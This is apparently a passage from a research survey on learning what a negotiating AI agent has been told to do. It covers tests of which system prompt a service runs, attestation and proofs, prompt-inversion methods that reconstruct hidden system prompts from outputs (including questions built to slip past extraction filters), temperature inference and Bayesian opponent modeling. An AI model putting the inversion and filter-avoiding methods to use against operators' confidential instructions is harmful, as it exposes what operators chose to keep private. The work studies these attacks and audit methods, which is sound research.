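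The null hypothesis is that the service and a reference model running the candidate prompt draw their answers from the same distribution. The tester sends the same questions to both and collects k answers to each question from each side. Software turns the answers into embeddings, averages them for each side, and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, s. It then pools the 2k answers to each question, deals them at random into two new groups of k, and computes the similarity again. It repeats this many times. If the two prompts are the same, it makes no difference which side an answer came from, and the random splits should look much like the real one. The p-value is

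p = (number of random splits with similarity of s or less) / (number of random splits).

If p falls below a chosen level (0.05 for Kröger and Barkett), the tester concludes that the prompts are distinct. Otherwise the result is "insufficient evidence". This does not prove that the prompts match, since too few questions, or badly chosen ones, lead to the same result.

Kröger and Barkett ran 650 comparisons on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, with five questions in each experiment. The test missed the difference in 10 of the 454 comparisons where the prompts differed (2.2%) and reported a difference in 5 of the 196 where they were identical (2.6%). The conditions were favorable, because most of the altered prompts added a religious outlook or sympathy for a conspiracy theory to a one-sentence prompt, and the questions were about religion or politics. Only 50 comparisons used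 a real product's prompt, and they all involved the same altered version of Grok 4's prompt.

A changed minimum price would be much harder to detect. If the minimum were $430 instead of $400, the laptop seller's agent would answer most questions the same way, and only offers in or near that range would reveal the difference.

The test can also be too sensitive. Kröger and Barkett note that Levin and colleagues could detect differences caused by typing errors in a prompt. A recovered prompt that has the right substance but different wording, like most of JustAsk's, could therefore fail. The tester also has to use the same base model, settings and tools, because a difference in any of these would change the answers too.

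Tests that look for changes in the model have the same difficulty. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service with a fully accessible reference model. A deviation may come from compression, further training, an injected prompt or a complete replacement of the model, and the test does not show which. Its questions resemble ordinary traffic because a provider that recognized them could send them to the unaltered model.

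*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI services, describes another test of this kind that needed about ten samples per question and had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of distortions. Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can only compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists a new system prompt among the changes that services undergo. Next-token probabilities make monitoring far more sensitive. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can use them to detect a single step of additional training, but only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter returned them.

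The owner of a prompt can make copies easier to detect by marking it in advance. *PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a few tokens that make the model give a distinctive, repeating output to one particular query. The owner sends that query to a suspected copy and measures how closely any part of the answer matches the expected output. The average similarity was 99.3%, and the marking reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by no more than 0.6%. The method can't help the laptop buyer, who doesn't control what the seller's prompt contains.

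### Proving which prompt is running

An operator willing to cooperate can offer stronger evidence. For example, it can use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. When software loads there, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the software changes. It then uses a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer to sign a report containing the hash. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved hashes, and trust in the manufacturer.

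A report made at start-up does not show where a particular reply came from. According to *Trust, but verify* (2025), an outsider who has confirmed that a model is running in the protected area still cannot confirm that the server uses it to answer requests. The system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) deals with this by including a hash of the input and output in the signed report. Its fingerprint covers a guardrail (a program that applies safety checks to the agent) but not the agent's instructions, because the developer's agent loads only afterward.

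Other designs cover more of the configuration. The signed report in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) covers the agent's code, model and policy, along with the user's input and the result, so it would include a system prompt that the operator stores with the code. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the prompt specifically and blocks the agent from running if the prompt's hash differs from the approved one. However, ATI is only a simulation. The same process runs the agent and checks it, and there is no signature that an outsider could verify.

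A matching hash shows that the running text is identical to an approved text. A buyer who has not seen the approved text has to trust whoever approved it. A buyer with a complete and exact copy could compute its hash and confirm that it matches, but even a paraphrase as close as JustAsk's version of the Explore prompt would give an unrelated hash.

Cryptographic proofs can show, without special hardware, that a model carried out a computation correctly. *From Models to Services* describes one system, zkLLM, that handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes per proof, which is slow for a negotiation that needs a proof with every message. Another system, TOPLOC, records fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations, which a checker can use to detect a change of model, prompt or numerical precision. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handles models of 70 billion parameters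 by proving only a sample of the steps. Each proof ties a prompt to its answer, but errors in the unproved steps can go undetected.

Most operators would want to prove what is running without revealing the prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists a cheaper system prompt among the substitutions a customer cannot see, and sets out to design a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer while the prompt stays hidden. With that proof, the laptop buyer would still not know the $400. But a seller that wants to be believed about a particular rule has to reveal the rule and prove that its agent is running it. This applies to the seller in Xie's model that gains a sale by proving its pricing is restrained.

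## Reconstructing a prompt from ordinary output

The laptop seller's agent may refuse every request for its instructions, and the shop may decline to prove anything about them. The agent still has to write messages to sell the laptop, and its instructions affect what it writes. Prompt inversion reconstructs the instructions from those messages.

Let x be the hidden prompt and y1, ..., yn the outputs that a counterparty has seen. The aim is to estimate

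p(x | y1, ..., yn),

the probability of each possible prompt given those outputs. If the model wrote each output separately, Bayes' rule gives

p(x | y1, ..., yn) ∝ p(x) × p(y1 | x) × ... × p(yn | x),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The term p(x) is how common a prompt is to begin with, and each p(yi | x) is how likely the model would be to write that output under that prompt. When the outputs answer the counterparty's own questions u1, ..., un, each term becomes p(yi | x, ui). In a negotiation every message also depends on the earlier ones, so each term has to take in the history as well.

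Trying every possible prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ prompts of just ten tokens. Most researchers therefore train a second model, called an inverter, on many pairs of prompts and outputs to predict a likely prompt from an output. Others search for a prompt that makes the original model reproduce the output.

### What output reveals about a prompt

A prompt affects the probabilities a language model gives to possible next tokens, including tokens that never appear in the reply. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared a model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the change. When the changed word was far back in the passage, the likely tokens kept almost the same probabilities. The probabilities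 still differed slightly, and much of the difference was among unlikely tokens. These differences are useful to someone who has the full list of probabilities, but a person who sees only the text mostly can't use them, because unlikely tokens seldom appear in it.

The text itself also contains clues, because models tend to echo their prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) found that models without chat training often repeat a prompt word for word, while chat models paraphrase it. In one example, the word "fear" in a reply revealed "afraid" in the prompt.

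But different prompts can produce the same output. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this leads to mistakes. A program searched for inputs that would make a tiny model trained on children's stories produce a given output. The original inputs, hidden from the program, were one to three random tokens. When the program had only one output token to match, 98.2% of the matches it found were the wrong input. With 25 output tokens, 15% were wrong, and with 50, none were.

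Longer output rules out more prompts, but only those that would have led to different text. If no offer comes near the seller's minimum price, pages of messages may not show whether that minimum is $400 or $430.

Any rule that has not yet come into play stays hidden for the same reason. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, describe a prompt that makes a chatbot act as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, after which it becomes a technology forecaster. Without the keyword, their method would recover only the historian. (The first author is Collin Zhang, not the Yiming Zhang of the 2023 extraction experiments.)

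### How researchers score a reconstruction

Suppose the hidden prompt contains the line "Accept no less than $400 for the laptop", and two inverters produce the guesses below. The scores range from 0 to 100, with each word counted as one token.

| Guess | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept no less than $430 for the laptop | 0 | 87.5 | 50 |
| Never sell the laptop for under $400 | 0 | 53.3 | 0 |

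Exact match gives credit only for a guess identical to the original. Token F1 ignores word order and combines precision, P, the share of the guess's tokens that are in the original, with recall, R, the share of the original's tokens that are in the guess:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The first guess has seven of the eight words right, so P, R and F1 are all 87.5%.

BLEU comes from machine translation research and does depend on word order. It measures what share of the guess's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occurs in the original. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a deduction if the guess is too short. For the first guess the shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5. Their product is 1/16, whose fourth root is 1/2. The second guess shares no run of three words with the original, so its score is 0. The second guess does much worse on both measures,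 even though it is the only one that would help the buyer.

A good paraphrase should in principle score high on cosine similarity between embeddings, the measure behind the consistency scores in *Just Ask*. The first guess would also score high despite the wrong price, and a high score may not mean much in any case. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues sent 27 published extraction requests to Llama 2 Chat, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The replies contained no exact recoveries and averaged a token F1 of 37.3 and a BLEU of 11.1, yet their average cosine similarity was 85.8.

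In tests by Morris and colleagues, GPT-3.5 guessed prompts after seeing a few examples, with a token F1 of only 19.4 but a cosine similarity of 77.9. Both teams used the same OpenAI embedding model, on which the useful part of the scale seems to start around 80. Ye and colleagues used a newer embedding model, and extraction requests like those in the baseline averaged 43.6 on their system prompts. The prompts differed too, but cosine similarities clearly cannot be compared across these papers. Nazir and colleagues left out cosine similarity because nearly every method scored high on it.

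Some teams also ask a language model whether two prompts would probably produce similar outputs. Zhang and colleagues found this judge unreliable. In one test, extra training raised their method's cosine similarity from 83.9 to 92.0 but cut the share of prompts the judge accepted from 77.2% to 54.5%. The judge also only predicts whether the outputs would be similar, and nobody runs the two prompts to check.

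### With next-token probabilities

Morris and colleagues built their inverter from T5, an open model with 222 million parameters that takes in one text and writes another. They replaced the input text with the 32,000 probabilities that Llama 2 gave to the possible first tokens of its reply, split into 42 pieces. They trained the inverter on about two million instructions of up to 64 tokens each and tested it on instructions they had held back. It recovered 27% of the prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B and 23% from the chat version. Exact recovery from the chat version fell to 8.2% and 6.6% on two collections of human-written prompts from outside the training data.

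Few services gave out all 32,000 probabilities. The team showed that an outsider could reconstruct the list through a setting that makes chosen tokens more likely, but recovering a single prompt this way could take hundreds of thousands of requests.

PILS, the method of Nazir and colleagues, uses the probabilities for many tokens of the reply instead of one. They made this affordable by using a fact about the last step of a language model's calculation. The final hidden state, h, is a list of D numbers. The model holds a fixed list of weights, wi, for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, and gives each token a score of wi · h. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

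pi = e^(wi · h) / S,

where S is the sum of e^(wj · h) over all V tokens. V is far larger than D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, V is 100,277 and D is about 4,600 by an outside estimate. All 100,277 probabilities therefore follow from about 4,600 numbers. In mathematical terms, the model's outputs lie in a space of only D dimensions.

An outsider can work back to those numbers by comparing each token with one reference token, r. The unknown sum S then cancels out:

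log pi − log pr = (wi − wr) · h.

Each difference is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. D of them are normally enough to determine h, just as two independent equations are enough to find two unknowns. The outsider does not know the weights, so they recover h only in a scrambled form, but the scrambling is the same every time and an inverter can learn to work with it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, less than a twentieth of the probabilities carry all the information in the full list.

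Nazir and colleagues trained their best inverter, PILS, on the first 32 tokens of each reply and tested it on 64. It exactly recovered 51% of the held-back prompts to Llama 2 Chat, more than double the earlier method's 23%. The biggest gain was on requests for computer code, from 17% with the best previous method to 60% with PILS. The longer stretch of output explains most of this gain, since a reply may not touch on some part of the prompt until well after its first few words. With the probabilities for just one token, PILS recovered 3.2% of the same requests.

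The 60% is also the best case. The inverter exactly recovered only 13% of a collection of everyday requests to the same model. On Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model, a somewhat smaller inverter setup recovered 22% of the code requests and 5% of the everyday ones. The team thinks Llama 3 Instruct is harder to invert because it was trained more thoroughly in safety and instruction-following.

Those were all prompts a user might type. To test PILS on hidden system messages, the team used one public collection of role descriptions and another of prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. Token F1 was 38 on the role descriptions and 34 on the store prompts, compared with 89 on the held-back user prompts. BLEU fell from 79 on the user prompts to 8 on the role descriptions and 11 on the store prompts. Extra training on 50 examples from each collection raised the F1 scores to 51 and 44. The team does not report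 how often PILS recovered a system message exactly. It attributes the lower scores to training that discourages models from revealing their system messages.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now give a score only for each token the model chose and no longer let users make other tokens more likely. This is too little access for PILS to work. Ellis and colleagues could still use it to estimate a model's depth and number of parameters, which would help a counterparty identify the base model. But someone haggling over a laptop normally receives messages with no scores.

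### With text alone

Zhang and colleagues' method, output2prompt, needs only the model's text output. In their main test, they ran each hidden user prompt 64 times, at a high temperature to vary the replies, and gave all 64 replies to an inverter. For Llama 2 Chat, the inverter recovered 21.1% of the prompts exactly, and its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 96.7 to the originals. The 2023 method, which needed probabilities, recovered slightly more prompts exactly (23.4%) but had a lower cosine similarity (93.6). Using more than 64 replies hardly helped. Because the inverter processed each reply separately before combining them, it needed little memory, and training took four hours on one graphics processor.

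Nobody outside the company can run a system prompt by itself, since every reply also answers a user's message. The team therefore sent each application four ordinary questions about what it does and when someone might use it. Each asked for 16 short items, which again made 64 outputs. Such questions contain no extraction request for a filter to block.

GPT-3.5, which was also the target model, wrote the test prompts from the names and descriptions of real GPT Store applications. The prompts were about 200 tokens long. Output2prompt's average token F1 on them was 74, and its BLEU score was 37. On 29 real GPT Store prompts, these scores fell to 38 and 6. Output2prompt may have learned how GPT-3.5 writes system prompts as well as how to infer them from output.

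Cosine similarity can stay high even when much of a prompt is lost, as a test with longer prompts shows. The hidden prompts averaged 433 tokens and the recovered ones averaged 204, less than half the length. Yet cosine similarity was 97.4, almost the same as the 97.8 for prompts of the usual length, while BLEU fell from 36.7 to 14.0. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a more concise version of the prompt. A high cosine similarity therefore doesn't show whether the recovered prompt includes a detail that matters to a buyer, such as the $400.

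Output2prompt transfers well between models. An inverter trained on GPT-3.5's outputs had a token F1 of 61 on GPT-4 and 69 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, without further training. PILS transferred less well, perhaps because it relies on numerical details that are specific to one model. A counterparty that is unsure which base model it faces would find output2prompt, which works from text, more useful.

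Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, built an inverter that reconstructs a prompt from a single reply. It is a language model trained to predict the previous token instead of the next one. To create the training data, the team had the target model write a 256-token passage starting from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then reversed the passages. They trained a new model on this data, then trained it a little more on 400 real prompts paired with the target's replies. The resulting inverter could start at the end of a reply and continue backward into the prompt.

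Suhail and colleagues tested PTP on 100 user prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, as the target. PTP had a BLEU score of 63, compared with 41 for the best version of output2prompt. Output2prompt again had the higher cosine similarity, 89 to 86. Suhail and colleagues also report an "exact match" score of 64.8 for PTP, which presumably gives some credit for partial matches. If it counted only prompts recovered in full, each of which has a token F1 of 100, the average F1 would have to be at least 64.8, but it was 63.6.

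In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt asked why option prices behave oddly near expiry and how to exploit this in a simple trading strategy, with code. The recovered prompt asked for the explanation and how to use it in trading, but not for the code. For a reply about researching competitors' prices, the inverter produced seven different prompts. One was exactly right, but a counterparty with only the reply could not have told which.

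Training the inverter takes about 38 million tokens of the target's output for each pass through the vocabulary. A counterparty with access to the same base model could generate these tokens itself. When Suhail and colleagues used a Qwen model to invert replies from Llama 2 Chat, the reconstructed prompts had a BLEU score of only 17.

### With the model's weights

Some companies, including the makers of Qwen and DeepSeek, publish the weights of their models and also run them as services. A counterparty may therefore have a complete copy of an agent's base model and lack only the prompt. Ye and colleagues designed Inv²A for this case. A trained component converts the text of the agent's replies into lists of numbers, and the target model takes these in place of normal text input and writes out the prompt. Because the model has already learned how prompts and replies relate, Inv²A needed only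 20% to 30% as much training data to match output2prompt.

The inverter recovered 10.4% of user prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt in the same tests. For system prompts, the team gave the inverter replies to eight questions for each of 500 prompts from the collection that GPT-3.5 had written. It recovered two of the 500 (0.4%) exactly. The average cosine similarity was 92.8 and a GPT-4o judge gave a score of 94.2, so the method usually got the gist of a system prompt but almost never its wording.

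SODA, a search program by Skapars and colleagues, needs no training on prompts. It starts with a trial input in which each position is an equal blend of every token in the vocabulary. It then uses the model's weights to calculate which small changes to the blends would bring the model's output closer to the real output. It makes those changes and repeats the process up to 100,000 times, restarting occasionally in case it is stuck. It stops when the input formed by the strongest token at each position reproduces the real output.

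SODA recovered far more inputs when it had more information about the output. Using the full list of probabilities for a single output token, it exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens to the children's story model. Using 25 tokens of text with no probabilities, it recovered 3.6%. Ordinary sentences were easier to recover than random tokens, and SODA recovered 95.7% of short extracts from children's stories. It never accepted a wrong input in the tests with full probabilities, so such a match is much stronger evidence than the agreement between repeated answers that *Just Ask* relied on.

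The longest input SODA recovered was 17 tokens, part of a children's story about someone called Buzzy. That was a selected example that took 100 parallel searches, and typical results get worse well before that length. SODA recovered 42% of random five-token inputs to Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and none of the ten-token ones. A full search on that model took about 25 minutes. In a test with personal data in inputs of 15 to 24 tokens, SODA recovered no input in full and less than 1% of the private tokens. The searcher also has to know the length of the hidden input or try each possible length.

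### How the test prompts compare with those of real agents

The table gives the main tests for each method. The exact rates come from different prompts and models, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Source | What the method needs | Length of hidden prompt | Main target | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | Up to 64 tokens | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 23–27% |
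| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for many tokens | Mostly the same collection | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 51%; 60% on code requests |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 text outputs | Up to 64 tokens (user) | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 21% |
| Ye and colleagues | Text outputs and weights | About 200 tokens (system) | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 0.4% |
| Suhail and colleagues | One text output | About 25–30 tokens | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Unclear |
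| Skapars and colleagues | Probabilities and weights | 1–10 random tokens | Story model, 0.03 billion | 79.5% |

The leaked Anthropic prompts that Patsakis and colleagues examined were on average at least a hundred times as long as the longest kind of prompt in the table. Output2prompt's inverter for system prompts could write at most 256 tokens, so it could not have reproduced one of them even with perfect information. The target models were also small by current standards. Several teams tried their inverters on larger models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but recovered the exact wording less well.

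A negotiating agent's instructions can be much shorter than a coding assistant's. The laptop seller's three rules would fit easily into 200 tokens, so length alone would not protect them. But the counterparty might see ten messages instead of 64, all about one laptop and each a response to the one before. It would also need an inverter trained on negotiating prompts. The system-prompt tests scored the text as a whole and did not check whether a number such as a minimum price was correct.

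### Inferring the sampling settings

Even a perfect inversion would not reveal the temperature or the other sampling settings, but they do affect how often an agent chooses each token. Suppose p1 and p2 are the model's own probabilities for two tokens, and q1 and q2 are the probabilities after the software has applied a temperature T. Then

log(q1 / q2) = log(p1 / p2) / T.

If the model assigns one token twice the probability of another, but the agent outputs it four times as often, then the sampling temperature is T = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

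Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, were the first to infer such settings from a service's output. Besides temperature, they covered top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling (also called top-p), which keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen total. They identified the sampling method almost perfectly and estimated its settings accurately, at a cost of between $0.80 and $40 for four versions of GPT-3. They applied the settings themselves and did not test a live product. They also needed the model's probabilities for at least the two most likely tokens. GPT-3's interface supplied these, but according to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial interfaces no longer do.

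A counterparty with its own copy of an open model can calculate those probabilities itself. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, uses such a copy to estimate temperature from finished text. The copy gives a score to every token that could have appeared at each point. The best estimate is the temperature at which the scores of the tokens that did appear add up to the total one would expect:

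Σ u(observed) = Σ E[u | T],

where u is a token's score before softmax and both sums run over the whole text.

In tests on 200-token passages, the estimate was usually close to the true temperature when the model used to make it had also written the text. It was unreliable at low temperatures, where different settings produce identical text, and at high temperatures, for reasons Mikhaylovskiy could not explain. Another model from the same family often worked nearly as well, but with an unrelated model the estimate sometimes had almost no connection with the true value.

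Detecting that a setting has changed is easier than measuring its new value. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* compared two open models at a temperature of 0.5 with the same models at various temperatures and nucleus sampling settings. Its test detected the differences more reliably than two standard statistical tests, but it does not give the new value.

A hidden prompt would make a negotiating agent's temperature harder to estimate. The passages in Mikhaylovskiy's tests each began from a single random token, so the copy had all the text the original model had. A buyer's copy would lack the laptop seller's instructions. The copy would assign a low probability to a sentence about store credit, even though the instructions made it almost certain, so the buyer would tend to overestimate the temperature. To estimate it accurately, the buyer would first need a good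 idea of what the prompt contains.

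## Inferring goals and limits from an agent's moves

An agent that sent only prices would reveal almost nothing to a prompt inverter, but a counterparty could still learn from the offers the agent accepted and refused. Economists worked out the mathematics of this kind of inference for human players in the 1960s.

### Types

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) considers two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Each firm's best price depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, what it thinks the rival believes about its own costs, what it thinks the rival thinks it believes, and so on without end. A model that tracks all these beliefs soon becomes unmanageable.

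Harsanyi replaced the endless series with a lottery that takes place before the game. Chance draws each firm's costs and financial resources, and also how much each firm knows about the other. A firm sees only its own draw, but both firms know the probability of every combination of draws. The draw determines the firm's type, which therefore includes its knowledge of the rival as well as its own costs. If c1 is a firm's own type and c2 is its rival's, the firm can calculate

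P(c2 | c1) = P(c1, c2) / P(c1)

and plan against each possible rival in proportion to its probability.

For an AI agent, the operator's choice of configuration replaces the lottery. The laptop seller's type would consist of its $400 minimum, its other rules and anything the shop has told it about buyers. Harsanyi's assumption that both sides know the odds fits this case badly, because a buyer rarely knows how often shops set their minimum a sixth below the list price, and its guess may differ from the seller's. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose probabilities conflict. In practice, a buyer has to start from its own estimate and revise it as the seller makes moves.

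### Bayes' rule for a sequence of moves

Suppose an agent with base model m and hidden configuration c has made moves a1, ..., aT, and that ht is everything both sides could see just before move t. Then

P(c | m, h) ∝ P(c | m) × P(a1 | m, c, h1) × ... × P(aT | m, c, hT).

P(c | m) is the prior, the probability the buyer gave to configuration c before the first move. Each other factor is a likelihood, the probability that an agent with that configuration would have made the move it did. The buyer's offers are also in the history, but they cancel out because they do not depend on the hidden configuration.

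Take an agent that is selling a used monitor. The buyer thinks its floor is either $80 or $95 and gives each a prior of 0.5. The buyer offers $90 and the agent refuses, then offers $92 and the agent refuses again. An agent with a floor of $95 should refuse both, so the buyer gives each refusal a probability of 0.98, which leaves 2% for mistakes. An agent with a floor of $80 could accept either offer but might hold out for more. The buyer thinks it would refuse $90 with probability 0.4 and, having done so, refuse $92 with probability 0.3. After the first refusal, the posterior on $95 is

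0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71.

This figure becomes the prior for the next move, and the second refusal raises it to

0.71 × 0.98 / (0.71 × 0.98 + 0.29 × 0.3) = 0.89.

These likelihoods describe one base model. Another model might bargain more stubbornly, refusing $90 with probability 0.8 and $92 with probability 0.7 even when its floor is $80. The same two refusals would then be much weaker evidence of a $95 floor, as the table of posteriors shows.

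| | Ordinary bargainer | Stubborn bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any offer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After it refuses $90 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| After it refuses $92 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Both columns use the same priors and moves. Knowledge of the base model affects the likelihoods, which are how often that model would make such a move under each possible instruction. A buyer that mistook the stubborn model for an ordinary one would be 89% sure of a floor when it should be only 63% sure, and might pay $95 for a monitor it could have bought for less.

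Dividing one likelihood by the other shows how much a move reveals. For the ordinary bargainer, the ratios are 0.98/0.4 and 0.98/0.3, so the two refusals together multiply the odds on $95 by eight. For the stubborn one, they multiply the odds by only 1.7. If the stubborn bargainer kept refusing at the last rate (0.98 against 0.7), the buyer would need five more refusals to be as sure as it was after two from the ordinary one, and many sales would be over by then.

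A buyer that does not know which model it faces can treat the model as another unknown. If both models are equally likely at the start, the two refusals bring the posterior probability of the $95 floor to 0.74. They also raise the probability of the stubborn model from 0.5 to 0.58, so the buyer learns a little about m as well as c.

The buyer has some control over the evidence it gets, through the offers it makes. A seller with either floor would refuse $50, so that refusal wouldn't help the buyer work out which floor the seller has. The buyer can distinguish the two kinds of seller only by making an offer they would answer differently. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, describes programs that plan this way, valuing an action partly for what the response may reveal. A test offer risks changing how the opponent behaves later, so some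 of these programs also work out how each possible response would affect the rest of the interaction.

### Opponent modeling in automated negotiation

The monitor buyer's method is what Albrecht and Stone call type-based reasoning. A program starts with several complete models of how an opponent might behave and shifts probability between them as it observes the opponent's moves. An expert may write the models, or the program may learn them from earlier opponents or from records of past play. If one of the models matches the opponent exactly or closely, the program can often identify it after a few moves.

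Policy reconstruction predicts the opponent's next action from its past actions, without a list of types. The oldest version, "fictitious play" from 1951, counts how often the opponent has taken each action. Later versions keep separate counts for different situations, and the number of situations grows very quickly. If the prediction depends on the last five observations and each can take ten values, the program may need 100,000 sets of counts, far more than it could fill with data from a single sale.

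Research on negotiation has put more work into utility reconstruction. Here the program assumes that the opponent is trying to get what it wants, and works back from its bids to its preferences. A 2008 program by Hindriks and Tykhonov, which the survey describes, handles negotiations over several issues at once. For the monitor, these might be the price, the warranty and the delivery date. The program assumes that the opponent scores a bid as a weighted sum,

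U = w1 × v1(x1) + ... + wn × vn(xn),

where wi is the importance of issue i and vi(xi) is how much the opponent likes the proposed outcome on that issue. The weights could take infinitely many values, so the program considers only a limited set of them and a few simple shapes for each v. This leaves a finite list of possible opponents, and Bayes' rule updates their probabilities after each bid. An earlier program by Coehoorn and Jennings also assumes a weighted sum but estimates the weights by kernel density estimation, which builds a smooth probability curve from individual data points.

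Both programs assume that the opponent chooses without randomness and does not change its behavior. A language model that samples its replies at an ordinary temperature violates the first assumption, so the likelihoods have to account for its randomness, as they do in the monitor example.

Other programs train on past negotiations to predict some property of the opponent, such as whether it is aggressive or defensive. The observer in Rani's study, for example, learned from earlier negotiations to estimate a secret budget. These programs can use almost any kind of information, but they do most of their learning beforehand and can be hard to update during a negotiation. Messages can also serve as evidence. The survey mentions a 2013 system that inferred players' preferences from their negotiation dialogue and used them to predict the players' actions.

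### Updating beliefs during play

*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent built for a competition in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion against human and AI opponents. Conventional software chooses the agent's numbers, and a language model writes the accompanying messages.

In the bargaining games, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and delay can cost them part of it. The opponent's type is its discount factor, δ, the fraction of a payoff's value that remains one round later. A player with a factor of 0.9 loses 10% per round and can afford to wait longer than one with 0.8. According to a classic result by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the player making the proposal should ask for

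share = (1 − δopp) / (1 − δown × δopp).

The agent keeps a list of possible values for δopp, each with a weight. When the opponent proposes a split, the agent compares the share the opponent asked for with the share that each candidate value predicts. It then multiplies the candidate's weight by

e^(−(predicted − observed)² / 2σ²).

This factor acts as the likelihood. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and shrinks as the error grows, with σ controlling how fast. The agent's estimate is the weighted average of the candidates.

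In live play, a single proposal once moved the agent's estimate of its opponent's discount factor from 0.819 to 0.92. If the agent's own discount factor were 0.9, Rubinstein's formula would cut its share from 69% to 47%. Arnold found that the opponents behind such jumps were erratic or had reversed direction, so their offers gave little evidence of any fixed degree of patience. The agent now moves its weights part of the way back after each update, by less as observations accumulate. In a test with a rational opponent whose true value was not on the agent's list of candidates, this cut the average error after three observations from 0.053 to 0.023.

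In price negotiations, the agent uses a cruder rule. It treats a refused price as a firm bound on the other side's limit and learns nothing from counteroffers. If a seller refuses $90, the agent concludes that the seller's floor is above $90. In the monitor example, that conclusion would be false whenever a seller with an $80 floor refused $90 to hold out for more, which even the ordinary bargainer does 40% of the time.

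Arnold also tested whether the estimates improved the agent's scores by replacing them with fixed assumptions and replaying the same simulated games. The average score fell from 0.238 to 0.234 in bargaining and from −0.251 to −0.262 in negotiation, and both changes were small enough to be noise. Some features of the test may have hidden a benefit. In about half of the simulated negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides. The agent also never asks for less than 30% or more than 70% in bargaining, whatever it believes about the opponent. Arnold wrote the 11 simulated opponents and did not measure the effect against live ones. In the competition, the agent came 55th out of 198 teams.

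### When the true type is not on the list

Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses a buyer has thought of. Suppose the buyer has records of ten separate sales in which the monitor agent received an offer of about $91 and refused seven times. An agent with a $95 floor would refuse such offers 98% of the time, and an ordinary one with an $80 floor about 35%. Neither fits the records well, and the shop may have been changing the floor from day to day. But if the buyer considers only the two fixed floors, the posterior on $80 is still 96%, because $95 fits even worse.

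Albrecht and Stone point out that a model can receive all the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong. As a remedy, they describe testing each model by itself. An agent with an $80 floor would refuse seven or more of the ten offers only 2.6% of the time, and one with a $95 floor would accept three or more of them less than 0.1% of the time. A buyer who ran these tests would have good reason to reject both hypotheses. It could then look for another model or use a cautious strategy that does not depend on knowing the agent's type.

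However, a list of types does not have to be perfect. The survey cites experiments with a pursuit game on a grid in which a program did well against opponents missing from its list, as long as the list included similar enough ones. For a price floor, a list of closely spaced values from $75 to $100 would be much safer than a list of only two values.

The opponent's type may also change during the interaction, as in the tests where the person represented tightens the limit at the third turn. A buyer who multiplies together likelihoods from the whole history will be slow to notice. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, deal with this in an agent for card and dice games by keeping two sets of beliefs about the opponent's style, z:

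b(z) = α × ball(z) + (1 − α) × brecent(z).

One set uses all past games and the other uses only the latest ones. A higher α makes the combined belief steadier but slower to adapt. Neither a high nor a low α helps much in a sale that ends after four offers.

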